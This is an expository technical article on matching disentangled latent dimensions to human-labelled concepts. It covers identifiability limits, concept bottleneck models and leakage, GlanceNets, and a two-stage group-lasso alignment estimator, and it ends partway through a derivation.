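# Mapping disentangled latent factors to human-labelled concepts: estimators, label requirements and error bounds

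## Why learned factors need labels to become concepts

In representation learning, a model turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a short list of numbers that summarises it. The representation is *disentangled* when each number follows one of the separate causes behind the data. For photographs of a mug, one number might follow the mug's position and another its colour. Under suitable assumptions, a model can learn such a list from unlabelled data, but the numbers then come in no fixed order, on no fixed scale and without names. Somebody who wants to use them, for example to check whether a medical model looked at the right feature of an x-ray, still needs human labels to find out which number corresponds to which concept. There are fairly precise statistical answers, at least in the simpler cases, to how to do this matching and when labels can determine it.

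### One object, three factors

Suppose a set of computer-rendered images shows a 3D object whose horizontal position, rotation and hue vary from image to image. These three properties are the *factors* $G = (G_1, G_2, G_3)$, the unobserved variables that generate the data. Each image is an *observation* $X$. A *mixing function* $f$, here the rendering program, turns factors into observations, so $X = f(G)$. An *encoder* is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps an image to a list of numbers $M = (M_1, M_2, M_3)$. Each of these numbers is a *learned dimension*. The encoder can succeed only if $f$ is invertible, meaning that different settings of the factors always give different images. A plain sphere would violate this condition because it looks the same at every rotation.

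A *concept*, $C$, is a property that people name and can label, such as "object hue". Concepts and factors need not coincide. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a colour-blind observer, who cannot tell apart wavelengths that help to cause the image. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025), the central work on matching learned dimensions to concepts, makes the stronger assumption in its basic setting that each concept corresponds to one factor, apart from an invertible change of scale. Its image experiments use a fuller version of the running example, with three position coordinates, two rotation angles, several colour and lighting variables and the object's shape.

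### What unlabelled images leave open

Suppose the encoder has separated the factors as well as possible, so that $M_1$ rises with rotation, $M_2$ falls as the object moves to the right, and $M_3$ is a nonlinear distortion of hue. Other arrangements would fit the images equally well. A common way to train an encoder is to pair it with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from $M$, and to penalise reconstruction errors. If $M_1$ and $M_3$ are swapped and the decoder's inputs are swapped to match, the rebuilt images stay the same. They also stay the same if $M_2$ is doubled and the decoder halves it. A convention such as unit variance can fix the size of the scale, but not whether $M_2$ rises or falls as the object moves to the right. Three dimensions can be ordered in 6 ways and ten in 3,628,800, and adding more images does not reduce these numbers. The pixels also don't contain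 the factors' names, such as "hue".

The argument so far assumes that the encoder separates the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this. For two or more independent factors, they construct infinitely many invertible functions that mix every factor into every other but leave the joint distribution unchanged. For example, if position $z_1$ and hue $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A renderer that receives the mixed pair and first undoes the mixing produces the same distribution of images as one that receives $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly. A representation that is disentangled for one of these generating processes is therefore entangled for the other, and, as *A Commentary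 on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses, infinite data would not help.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without ground-truth labels. They also could not confirm that more disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed for later prediction tasks, which weakens the case for using disentanglement to save labels. Matching dimensions to concepts is a narrower task than prediction in general, so this finding does not refute the label savings claimed for matching, but it does mean that nobody should take them for granted.

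The theorem does not rule out methods that make extra assumptions. *Causal representation learning* methods recover factors, including dependent ones, from observations under stated assumptions. Some use sequences in time; others use pairs of observations that differ in a known way, records of interventions (experiments that force a factor to a chosen value) or restrictions on the form of the mixing function. Handling dependent factors matters because factors in real data are often correlated. If most of the red objects are on the left, for example, hue and position are correlated, but one could still repaint an object without moving it, so a good encoder should keep the two apart. These methods typically recover the factors *up to permutation and element-wise transformation*, which means that labels are still needed to determine the order of the factors and undo an invertible rescaling or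 bending of each.

### Spending the labels on raw pixels

A more direct way to obtain named concepts is to skip the unlabelled stage. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of labelled concepts from the input and then predict the final output from those concepts alone. They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent scheme, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the first part's predictions. In the joint scheme, both parts are trained together to minimise a weighted sum of concept error and task error. In all three, the network has to learn the whole mapping from pixels to concepts from the concept labels.

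Labelled concepts let a user correct the model. A radiologist who sees that it has labelled an artefact as a bone spur can change that one value, and the predicted severity of the arthritis changes accordingly. The joint model was slightly more accurate than a standard network on knee x-rays, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441, and slightly less accurate on bird photographs, where it misclassified 19.9% of the images against 17.5%.

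The bottleneck models required many labels. The bird data set has 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes, which makes about 1.3 million entries if every photograph has its own. Because these annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its members the same values. This works for attributes that members of a species share, such as the wing colour of crows, but it would not work for the x-rays, because two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different bone spurs. The x-ray data set has 36,369 data points, with ten concepts that radiologists assess. Training an ordinary network and reading the concepts off its inner layers afterwards was less accurate. Linear probes (linear models fitted to a network's internal activations) had an average concept error of 9.3% on the birds, against about 3% for the bottleneck models.

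Correlation causes a second problem, which more labels do not solve. Suppose again that most red objects stand on the left. A network that learns "hue" from labels can lower its error by relying partly on position, and it will still do well on held-out images from the same skewed collection. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Concept bottleneck models can also encode other information in the values they use to predict concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design in which each concept has its own coordinate, and for a yes-or-no concept the model uses a logistic function to convert this coordinate into a probability. Coordinates of 5 and 9 both mean "almost certainly yes", so the difference between them can carry other information.

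*Concept leakage* is information in a learned concept that does not belong to its intended meaning. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated a well-known test for leakage devised by Mahinpei and colleagues. They trained a bottleneck model only on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 5, with full labels for these two concepts, then tested whether the learned concepts could be used to tell even from odd among the other eight digits. The concepts should be useless for this task, but a linear classifier using them scored about 28% on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100% (perfect), equivalent to about 64% accuracy.

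A second test is closer to the running example. The training images showed simple shapes that varied in form, size and rotation but barely in position, and the task afterwards was to classify images by position. The bottleneck model leaked 80%. Marconato and colleagues attribute the leakage to statistical dependence between the factors that vary in training and those that stay fixed. Under this dependence, better labels for the varying factors increase leakage, because a representation that matches those factors more closely also carries more information about the factors it should ignore.

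Marconato and colleagues defined leakage in their later causal account. For a target $Y$ that depends only on factors outside the intended concepts, leakage is the gain in expected log-likelihood of the best predictor of $Y$ that uses the learned concepts over the best predictor that has no input. The gain is zero if the learned concepts hold no information about the outside factors.

### From GlanceNets to two stages

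GlanceNets was also the first step towards a remedy. It proposed calling a representation interpretable when it is *aligned* with factors that people understand. Alignment requires each learned dimension to depend on only one factor and to rise or fall steadily with it. Reordering or rescaling the dimensions preserves alignment. Disentanglement alone is not enough, because a dimension could depend only on hue yet give neighbouring shades distant values, so that nobody could guess what a change in the value means.

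A GlanceNet is an encoder and decoder with a classifier on top. Its training objective adds a penalty for disagreement with concept labels, so the labels still shape the encoder. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the GlanceNet was better aligned than a concept bottleneck model with the same supervision. On the simple-shapes data set, both models were already well aligned when only 1% of the training images were labelled, but that is still roughly 5,900 images.

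The leakage results are weaker evidence for alignment than they first appear. A GlanceNet cut leakage on the digits to about 2% by flagging about 85% of the test images as unfamiliar, and the experimenters gave every flagged image a random label. Without this rejection step, leakage rose to around 30% on the digits and 98% on the simple shapes, where it was worse than the bottleneck model's. Training for disentanglement gave no protection on images unlike those in the training set, and any later method that builds on a disentangled encoder has the same weakness.

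In their 2023 account, Marconato and colleagues considered how people attach names to learned dimensions. In their example, a user has one knob per factor and a display of $M$. She turns the hue knob, sees that only $M_3$ moves, and labels it "hue". They used this example to estimate roughly how many labels $\ell$ independent yes-or-no concepts require. If an arbitrary invertible function links the concepts to the learned dimensions, finding it may take up to $2^\ell$ examples, because such a function is in effect a lookup table with $2^\ell$ rows. If the dimensions are aligned with the concepts, turning each knob once is enough, so the number of examples grows in proportion to $\ell$. For ten concepts, that is 1,024 examples in the first case and about ten in the second.

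The small number of labels depends on being able to intervene on one factor while holding the others fixed. Someone with a set of photographs cannot change an object's colour and leave the rest of the scene as it was. In ordinary labelled images, all the factors vary at once and are often correlated. The GlanceNets paper reports two shortcomings of its method. The method aligns to the factors behind the data instead of to a particular person's vocabulary, and it needs a moderate but non-trivial number of annotations.

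*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema et al., NeurIPS 2025) splits concept learning into two stages. First, an existing causal representation learning method trains the encoder without concept labels. The encoder then stays fixed, and a small labelled sample serves only to estimate the *alignment map*, the function from learned dimensions to concepts. In the basic setting, this map consists of a permutation, which assigns a dimension to each concept, and one transformation per dimension, which converts its scale. The labelled sample can be purely observational, and the concepts may be correlated. According to the abstract, a linear estimator has a guarantee that holds with high probability at a finite sample size, and a more flexible estimator converges to the right answer as the sample grows.

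Splitting the work into two stages plausibly reduces the number of labels needed, because the labels no longer have to train the encoder. But "without interventions" describes only the labelling stage, and some of the available encoders need interventional data for training. Rajendran and colleagues (2024), discussed by Fokkema and colleagues, object that causal representation learning often requires too many assumptions of this sort, and they settle for a weaker form of recovery. The two-stage method needs little additional data if a suitable encoder, or the data to train one, is already available.

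### Regression with a sparsity penalty

The second stage needs a procedure that looks at labelled images and decides which dimension carries hue. Regression is the natural candidate. Put every variable on a scale with mean zero and write the labelled hue as a weighted sum of the learned dimensions plus noise:

$$C = b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2 + b_3 M_3 + \text{noise}.$$

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared gap between the two sides. If only $M_3$ carries hue, the true values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, but their estimates will not be, because in a small sample some of the noise happens to line up with rotation or position. The three estimates might be 0.06, −0.04 and 0.85. With only three dimensions, it is still easy to see that $M_3$ carries hue. One encoder in the image experiments of Fokkema and colleagues (in the second version of their preprint) has 32 dimensions.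 With 20 labelled images, ordinary regression then has more unknown weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels equally well.

A sparsity penalty deals with this by charging for every weight. The best-known version, the lasso, minimises

$$\text{average squared gap} + \lambda\,(|b_1| + |b_2| + |b_3|),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. When the dimensions are uncorrelated in the sample and have unit variance, the effect is simple: the lasso moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to exactly zero if it would cross over. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the three estimates above become 0, 0 and 0.75. The procedure has picked out $M_3$, at the cost of understating its weight. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues had already described a penalised linear regression of this type as one option for measuring how well a finished representation is aligned.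 They noted that it cannot account for relations that rise or fall steadily along a curve, and they advocated measuring the two requirements of alignment separately instead. Fokkema and colleagues use a relative of the lasso, the group lasso, to find the alignment map itself; it lets each dimension enter through several features, so that the relation can curve, and keeps or drops those features together.

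The earlier arithmetic relied on the dimensions being uncorrelated. In a labelled sample where the red objects are mostly on the left, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are correlated, and the regression may split the weight for hue between them or assign it to the wrong one. If they were perfectly correlated, no number of labels from that collection would be enough to tell which one is hue.

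## When labels can determine the mapping

Perfect correlation is one obstacle that more labels cannot remove, but there are others. Suppose an annotator could label an unlimited number of images. Random labelling errors would average out, and a regression could learn the average hue label for every combination of $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ that occurs in the collection. The regression might still fail to show that $M_3$ carries hue, because of the encoder, the choice of images or the concept itself.

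### What the encoder has to recover

A statistical model is *identifiable* if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Unlabelled images don't determine the order or scale of the latent dimensions, so researchers use a weaker condition, identifiability *up to* a class of changes. Under this condition, two settings that produce the same distribution can differ only by a change from that class. A smaller class leaves fewer possible mappings to rule out with labels.

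Fokkema and colleagues describe such a class by comparing two mixing functions, $f$ and $h$, that account for the same images. Inverting them gives two lists of factors for an image $x$. The two models are equivalent if

$$f^{-1}(x) = A\,T\big(h^{-1}(x)\big)\quad\text{for every image } x,$$

where $T$ applies an invertible function to each coordinate separately and $A$ is an invertible matrix. If $A$ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, it only reorders the coordinates. The factors are then identifiable up to permutation and element-wise transformation. Some methods do better and leave only the scale of each coordinate open, so that $T$ merely multiplies. If $A$ can be any invertible matrix, each entry in one list may be a weighted sum of all the entries in the other.

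Some encoders separate groups of factors without separating the factors inside each group. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) call a group *block-identified* if the encoder's output for it is a smooth invertible function of the group as a whole. The output then contains all the information about the group and none about the other factors, but it may mix the group's factors together. If the group has only one factor, that factor is recovered on its own. Their method uses several views of the same thing, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample from one patient, each of which depends on only some of the factors. In their example with six factors and four views, the first view depends on factors 1 to 5 and the second on factors 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. An encoder that keeps only what these two views share recovers factors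 1, 2, 3 and 5 as a block. All four views share only factors 1 and 2, which form a smaller block.

The rendered object's three position coordinates might form a block. Labels could then show which group of dimensions holds position, but horizontal position need not correspond to a single dimension.

### Why the map is a permutation with one function per concept

Fokkema and colleagues assume that the encoder and the concepts both identify the factors up to permutation and element-wise transformation. The map from learned dimensions to concepts must then have the same form. The assumption about the encoder means that each factor is an invertible function of one learned dimension:

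$$G_i = t_i\big(M_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a permutation. The assumption about the concepts means that each concept is an invertible function of one factor:

$$C_j = s_j\big(G_{\tau(j)}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is another permutation. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$C_j = s_j\Big(t_{\tau(j)}\big(M_{\sigma(\tau(j))}\big)\Big).$$

The composition of two permutations is a permutation, and the same holds for invertible functions. If we write $\pi(j)$ for $\sigma(\tau(j))$ and $T_j$ for the composed function, the equation becomes $C_j = T_j(M_{\pi(j)})$, which is the alignment map of the basic setting.

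In the running example, suppose that $M_2 = -2G_1$, where $G_1$ is horizontal position, and that annotators record the distance from the left edge as $C_1 = 10 + 5G_1$. Then $C_1 = 10 - 2.5M_2$. The negative sign corrects the reversed direction and the other numbers convert the scale. The derivation does not depend on how the factors are distributed, so it holds whether they are correlated or independent.

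The derivation shows that a suitable map exists. For labels to find it, no other map of the same form may fit equally well. Suppose that two candidates fit the average labels for concept $j$, one using dimension $k$ and the other using dimension $k'$. Then $T_j(M_k) = T'_j(M_{k'})$ on practically every labelled image. Undoing $T_j$ on both sides gives

$$M_k = T_j^{-1}\big(T'_j(M_{k'})\big),$$

so each of the two dimensions can be computed from the other throughout the collection. If no pair of dimensions has this property, unlimited labels leave only one permutation. Correlation short of this, however strong, is not an obstacle in principle.

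### Factors that never come apart

The exception is when two factors match exactly in the labelled data, for example when the objects run from red on the far left to blue on the far right. This match remains an obstacle even if the encoder learned to separate hue from position on a more varied collection.

Suppose $M_2$ and $M_3$ have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and the hue label equals $M_3$. The best straight-line prediction of hue from $M_2$ alone has a mean squared error of $1-\rho^2$, while $M_3$ predicts hue perfectly. The error from using the wrong dimension therefore falls from 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.02 at 0.99. Any gap above zero is enough to identify $M_3$ with unlimited labels, but a gap of 0.02 is easy to miss with a few noisy ones. Guarantees for finite samples therefore put a much stricter limit on correlation.

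At $\rho = 1$ the gap disappears, and every pair of weights with $b_2 + b_3 = 1$ fits perfectly. The sparsity penalty is the same for $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it cannot determine which is correct. The choice doesn't affect predictions within the collection, but on a new image of a red object on the right, the model that picked $M_2$ calls the object blue. Labelling some images of this kind would have shown which weights were correct.

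Dependence among three dimensions is less harmful. Suppose that $M_1 = (M_2 + M_3)/\sqrt{2}$ in every labelled image, that $M_2$ and $M_3$ are uncorrelated, and that the concept equals $M_1$. Ordinary regression cannot distinguish a weight of 1 on $M_1$ from weights of about 0.71 on each of $M_2$ and $M_3$. But neither $M_2$ nor $M_3$ alone reproduces the concept, so assuming that each concept uses only one dimension is enough to identify $M_1$. The lasso also favours $M_1$, because the absolute weights sum to 1 for that solution and about 1.41 for the other.

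Labels also determine $T_j$ only over the values that occur among the labelled objects. If all of these objects are between red and yellow, the labels don't show how $M_3$ encodes blue, unless the function has a simple form, such as a straight line, that fixes the rest. This may not matter in practice. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe, whose explanations need a correct meaning for red but perhaps not for blue.

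### Rotated representations and missing factors

Suppose next that the encoder has recovered the factors only up to a rotation, as in the mixed pair that Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows. With position $G_1$ and hue $G_2$ independent and of unit variance, its output is

$$M_1 = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two dimensions together contain all the information about position and hue, and a regression of hue on both recovers it exactly as $G_2 = (M_1 - M_2)/\sqrt{2}$. But each dimension alone accounts for only half of hue's variance, so matching hue to a single dimension requires an arbitrary choice, and the chosen dimension carries as much information about position as about hue. In terms of the earlier definition, $A$ is a rotation instead of a permutation.

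Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict hue can use the dense regression, which gives every dimension a weight. This requires more labels, because it also uses them to help separate the factors. For ten concepts and ten dimensions, a dense linear map has 100 unknown weights, compared with ten weights and a permutation in the matched case. If the encoder has mixed the factors nonlinearly, the dense linear regression fails too, and the labels are needed to train a more flexible model.

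A concept can also lack a counterpart among the factors. For example, annotators might label objects "expensive" using knowledge of the market that is not visible in the image. If the label is unrelated to everything the encoder recovered, the regression assigns no weight to any dimension, which makes the absence clear. A partial relation is worse. If most of the expensive objects happen to be blue, the regression gives weight to the hue dimension, and even unlimited labels would make this estimate more precise without making "expensive" an appropriate name for that dimension. A poor fit is a warning, but noisy labels can also cause it. One way to distinguish these causes is to have two people label the same images. If their labels match each other much better than the regression's predictions match either set, the representation lacks something they are using, or the regression is too rigid.

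Marconato and colleagues expect such mismatches to be common, because people choose concepts that are useful to them and not necessarily those that generate the data. The factors behind a ripe apple's appearance include biological processes in the tree, but most people don't understand these and go by redness instead. Vocabulary also differs between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to the patient. The assumption that every concept corresponds to one factor is therefore partly an assumption about the annotator. It excludes concepts that combine several factors, which require a different form of map.

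### Do the labels have to come from interventions?

Marconato and colleagues (2023) define alignment between a representation and a person's concepts primarily in terms of interventions. Their definition keeps the two requirements from GlanceNets but allows for independent noise, $M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$, so $M_j$ need only rise or fall steadily with its own factor on average. It also makes the first requirement causal. As long as its own factor stays fixed, $M_j$ must not change even when someone forces the other factors to new values.

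This definition is looser than the basic setting of Fokkema and colleagues because it allows noise in the encoder and lets several dimensions follow the same factor, as when one dimension gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Requiring a steady rise or fall adds little for continuous factors, since Fokkema and colleagues assume smooth invertible functions, and a continuous invertible function on an interval cannot change direction.

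Marconato and colleagues measure violations of the first requirement with an interventional test. They fix the hue, set the other factors to the values that shift the distribution of $M_3$ most, record the size of that shift, and average it over hues. An average of zero means that $M_3$ depends on hue alone. Correlations cannot replace this test, because a dimension that depends only on hue will still correlate with position if most of the red objects are on the left.

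Interventions become more important when one concept causes another. In an example from the same work, heating metal changes its colour. Raising the temperature should therefore change both the temperature and colour dimensions, while changing the colour directly, for instance with paint, should change only the colour dimension. In unpainted metal, colour might follow temperature so closely that observation could not distinguish the two dimensions, but a single painted piece could be enough to tell them apart.

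Fokkema and colleagues object that this approach requires interventions on the data-generating process and annotations of those interventions. They instead make a stronger assumption about the encoder, that each learned dimension already follows exactly one factor. This does not then have to be tested, and labels are needed only to identify which factor each dimension follows and on what scale. Labelled observations are enough for that, provided that no two factors are interchangeable in the dataset.

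The disagreement is narrower than this exchange suggests. Marconato and colleagues themselves describe the usual way of transferring names as collecting annotated inputs, feeding them to the encoder and looking for matches, and they present the knobs as an analogy for this. In their causal model, the factors affect $M$ only through the image, so setting every factor by hand produces the same distribution of $M$ as finding an image in which the factors happen to have those values. Intervention would therefore be redundant if annotators labelled every factor and every combination occurred.

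Real datasets fall short of this because some combinations never occur and some factors have no labels. Suppose that red objects tend to appear in dim light and that nobody labelled the lighting. A dimension that mixes hue with brightness could then look like a dimension for hue alone. Intervening on the lighting would reveal the mixture, but the two-stage method assumes there is none. Labelled observations are enough to name dimensions that are already clean, but in a case like this they cannot show that the dimensions are clean. Accepting this limitation to save labels seems reasonable as long as there is independent evidence for the quality of the encoder.

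A correct match also doesn't establish what happens when someone changes $M$ itself. Marconato and colleagues describe a machine whose temperature and colour dimensions both match the person's concepts but whose own causal model has no link between them. Heating the metal changes both dimensions, but raising the temperature inside the machine's model changes only the temperature dimension. People can reason about changes to the representation as they would about changes to the object only if the machine's causal model also agrees with theirs.

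### Finding the right axes after training

Other work obtains identifiable concepts from different assumptions. The closest to the rotation problem is *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), which searches the output space of a trained encoder for the directions that correspond to the original components. If the components are independent, results from *independent component analysis*, a classical method for separating mixed signals, apply. For dependent components, the paper proposes two criteria, disjoint mechanism analysis and the less restrictive independent mechanism analysis, and proves that both recover the components up to permutation and scale. As their names suggest, these criteria constrain how the components act instead of requiring them to be statistically independent.

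The tests cover autoencoders trained on correlated data, encoders trained for classification, and the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The paper reports that its methods still outperformed the alternatives as the conditions became harder. An analysis of this kind could turn a rotated representation into one with a single direction per component, which a person could then match to the labels. The analysis cannot name the directions, so a person still has to find out which one is hue and whether it rises or falls with the label.

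### Concepts from filtered collections

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover only the concepts of interest, rather than every factor. It assumes that images have some representation $Z$ in which these concepts are linear, though the function from $Z$ to images may be arbitrarily nonlinear. An elementary concept is a direction $a$, and it has the value $b$ in images where $\langle a, Z\rangle = b$. The brackets denote the sum of the coordinates of $Z$, weighted by those of $a$. The representations of these images lie on a flat slice of the space, called an *affine subspace*. If $a$ stands for redness, one slice contains the dark red objects and a parallel slice contains the pale red ones.

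The data consist of one general collection and several collections filtered by concept. Because people judge concepts imprecisely, the filter is noisy: it keeps an image with a probability that falls off as a bell curve with the distance between $\langle a, Z\rangle$ and $b$. Compared with the general collection, the log-odds that an image comes from the filtered one are then

$$-\frac{\langle a, Z\rangle^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,\langle a, Z\rangle}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

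where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart can learn these log-odds from the images without access to $Z$.

In the simplest case, two collections are filtered for redness, one at the value 1 and the other at 3. Subtracting one set of log-odds from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves $2\langle a, Z\rangle/\sigma^2$ plus a constant. This difference equals redness up to scale and shift. The general theorem extends this cancellation to $n$ concepts. It requires linearly independent concept directions, collections varied enough for the squares to cancel while every linear term remains, and, for any two concepts, a collection filtered by the first but not the second.

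Under these conditions, $n+2$ collections, including the general one, are typically enough to recover each concept's value up to order, scale and shift, whatever the dimension of $Z$. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, Rajendran and colleagues need about seven collections, and they estimate that standard causal representation learning would need about 1,000. Everything outside the chosen concepts remains unidentified. In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. The simulations followed the theory's assumptions, so they test the learning algorithm more than the assumptions.

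People apply their judgement through the filter instead of labelling each image. The theorem doesn't require a record of which concepts were used for which collection, because the proof shows that this can be inferred from the data. Naming the concepts does require that information. Someone who remembers how each collection was made can name them, because the conditions ensure that no two concepts have the same pattern of presence and absence across the collections.

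### Concepts from differences between classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the linearity assumption and use ordinary class labels. Each image has a class, and each class depends on some of the hidden concepts. In their example, the class "shark" involves "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the class "turtle" involves "ocean" and "shell". The concepts must be independent given the class, the mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and the learned model must not use more links between classes and concepts than the true model.

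Comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts in the other. Comparing sharks with turtles separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but it does not separate "predator" from "sleek body". To separate concepts like these, Zheng and colleagues introduce a condition called *structural diversity*. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has the concept and the remaining classes together have all the other concepts. Sharks and turtles alone do not meet this condition for "predator", because turtles also lack a sleek body. Adding a class of sleek animals that are not predators would satisfy the condition for "predator".

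If the condition holds for every concept that varies with class, each of these concepts can in theory be recovered up to permutation and an invertible function. The two-stage method requires the same form of recovery from its encoder. Concepts that do not vary with class, such as lighting, are recovered together as one block. When only some concepts meet the condition, the pairwise comparisons still separate part of the representation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can distinguish dog breeds whose only concepts are "barks" and "furry". In their experiments on photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled.

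To name the learned concepts, they varied one at a time and looked at the reconstructed pictures. For pullovers in a clothing data set, they called three of the concepts "sleeve length", "torso length" and "shoulder width". This method requires a decoder and changes that people can recognise, and the names depend on visual judgement.

The theory also recovers the table of which classes use which concepts, up to the order of the concepts, which suggests a second way to name the learned concepts. Structural diversity implies that no two concepts have the same row. Someone who knows that sharks are predators and turtles are not could, in principle, fill in a named version of the table, with one entry per class and concept, and match its rows to the recovered ones, without labelling any concept in an individual image. This would not determine the scale, so converting the learned "sleeve length"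 into centimetres would still require measuring some sleeves and fitting a curve.

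## Matching dimensions to concepts with the group lasso

The alignment map requires finding the learned dimension that matches each concept and fitting a curve to it. Fokkema and colleagues do both with the same set of regressions. Their linear estimator takes $n$ labelled images, $d$ learned dimensions and $d$ concepts, and works as follows.

1. Apply a *feature map* $\varphi$, a fixed list of $p$ functions, to every learned dimension. Dimension $j$ then has a matrix $\Phi_j$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Placed side by side, these matrices form $\Phi$, which has $dp$ columns.
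2. Centre and *whiten* each $\Phi_j$, so that its columns have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. Centre the labels too.
3. For each concept $i$, with labels $C_i$, find the coefficients $\hat\beta_i$ that minimise
$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert C_i-\Phi\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert\beta^j\rVert .$$
Here $\beta^j$ contains the $p$ coefficients of dimension $j$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary Euclidean length.
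4. Enter the lengths $\lVert\hat\beta_i^j\rVert$, the *group norms*, in a table with one row per concept and one column per dimension.
5. Choose the one-to-one assignment $\hat\pi$ of dimensions to concepts with the largest total, $\sum_i\lVert\hat\beta_i^{\hat\pi(i)}\rVert$.

The coefficients in the chosen group give the transformation from $M_{\hat\pi(i)}$ to the concept. The penalty makes them somewhat too small, but once the permutation is known, one can re-estimate them with an ordinary regression on the chosen dimension alone.

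The pseudocode in the second version of the preprint omits the factor $1/n$ that the objective in the text includes. Anyone who chooses $\lambda$ for the objective in the text but follows the pseudocode would therefore apply a penalty that is $n$ times too weak, which is 1,000 times too weak with 1,000 labels.

### Features and whitening

The estimator is linear in its coefficients but can also fit curves. With the simplest feature map, $\varphi(m)=m$, each concept is a rescaled copy of one dimension. Splines fit curves made of joined segments. Fokkema and colleagues used splines in their synthetic tests with 4 or 8 knots (the ends and joints of the segments) and degree 1 or 3, giving 4 to 10 features per dimension. They also tried 2 to 8 random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly drawn frequencies.

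With more features per dimension, a regression can fit a more complicated curve, but it also fits more noise and is harder to interpret. Suppose the label noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a dimension is unrelated to the concept. Regressing $n$ labels on that dimension's $p$ whitened features alone still gives a coefficient vector with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. With 20 labels, that is about $0.22\sigma$ for one feature and $0.71\sigma$ for ten. The factor $\sqrt{p}$ makes the penalty grow with $p$ at the same rate as this noise.

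To whiten a group, one subtracts the column means and multiplies the matrix by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. Afterwards $\Phi_j^\top\Phi_j/n$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert\Phi_j\beta^j\rVert^2=\lVert\beta^j\rVert^2 .$$

The group norm is therefore the standard deviation, over the labelled images, of the curve the regression fits to $M_j$. This makes the entries in a row comparable. Without whitening, if the encoder output $M_3$ on twice the scale, the regression would need coefficients half as large to fit the same line, which would halve both the penalty on $M_3$ and its score.

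Whitening requires more labelled images than features per dimension, and no centred feature may be a linear combination of the others. A full set of B-splines, the usual spline features, fails the second requirement because the functions add up to one at every point, and so to zero after centring. One of them must therefore be dropped. New images are centred and whitened with the means and matrix computed from the labelled images.

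Fokkema and colleagues introduce whitening as a step that loses no generality. The regression can still express the same curves, but whitening changes how it penalises them. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) points out that making the columns of each group orthonormal first does not generally solve the original problem. The whitened version penalises the size of the fitted curve instead of the size of the raw coefficients. Simon and Tibshirani (2012), in *Standardization and the Group Lasso Penalty*, argue that the original penalty seems designed for uncorrelated features and that a different penalty is generally more effective when features are correlated. Neighbouring spline features overlap and are therefore correlated, so whitening is probably the better choice here.

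### How whole groups vanish

The penalty in step 3 makes this regression a group lasso. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed it for problems such as the analysis of variance, where several columns of a regression belong to one variable. Its effect is easiest to see when features of different dimensions are uncorrelated in the labelled sample. For one concept with labels $C$, define

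$$z^j=\frac{1}{n}\Phi_j^\top C .$$

This vector contains the covariances between the concept and the features of dimension $j$. Because of the whitening, it is also the coefficient vector from an ordinary regression on that dimension alone. Multiplying out the squared error gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert C-\Phi\beta\rVert^2=\text{constant}+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert\beta^j-z^j\rVert^2 ,$$

so the problem splits into a separate one for each dimension, which is to minimise $\lVert\beta^j-z^j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{p}\,\lVert\beta^j\rVert$. The penalty depends only on the length $r$ of $\beta^j$. For any given length, the squared error is smallest when $\beta^j$ points in the same direction as $z^j$, which leaves

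$$(r-\lVert z^j\rVert)^2+\lambda\sqrt{p}\,r$$

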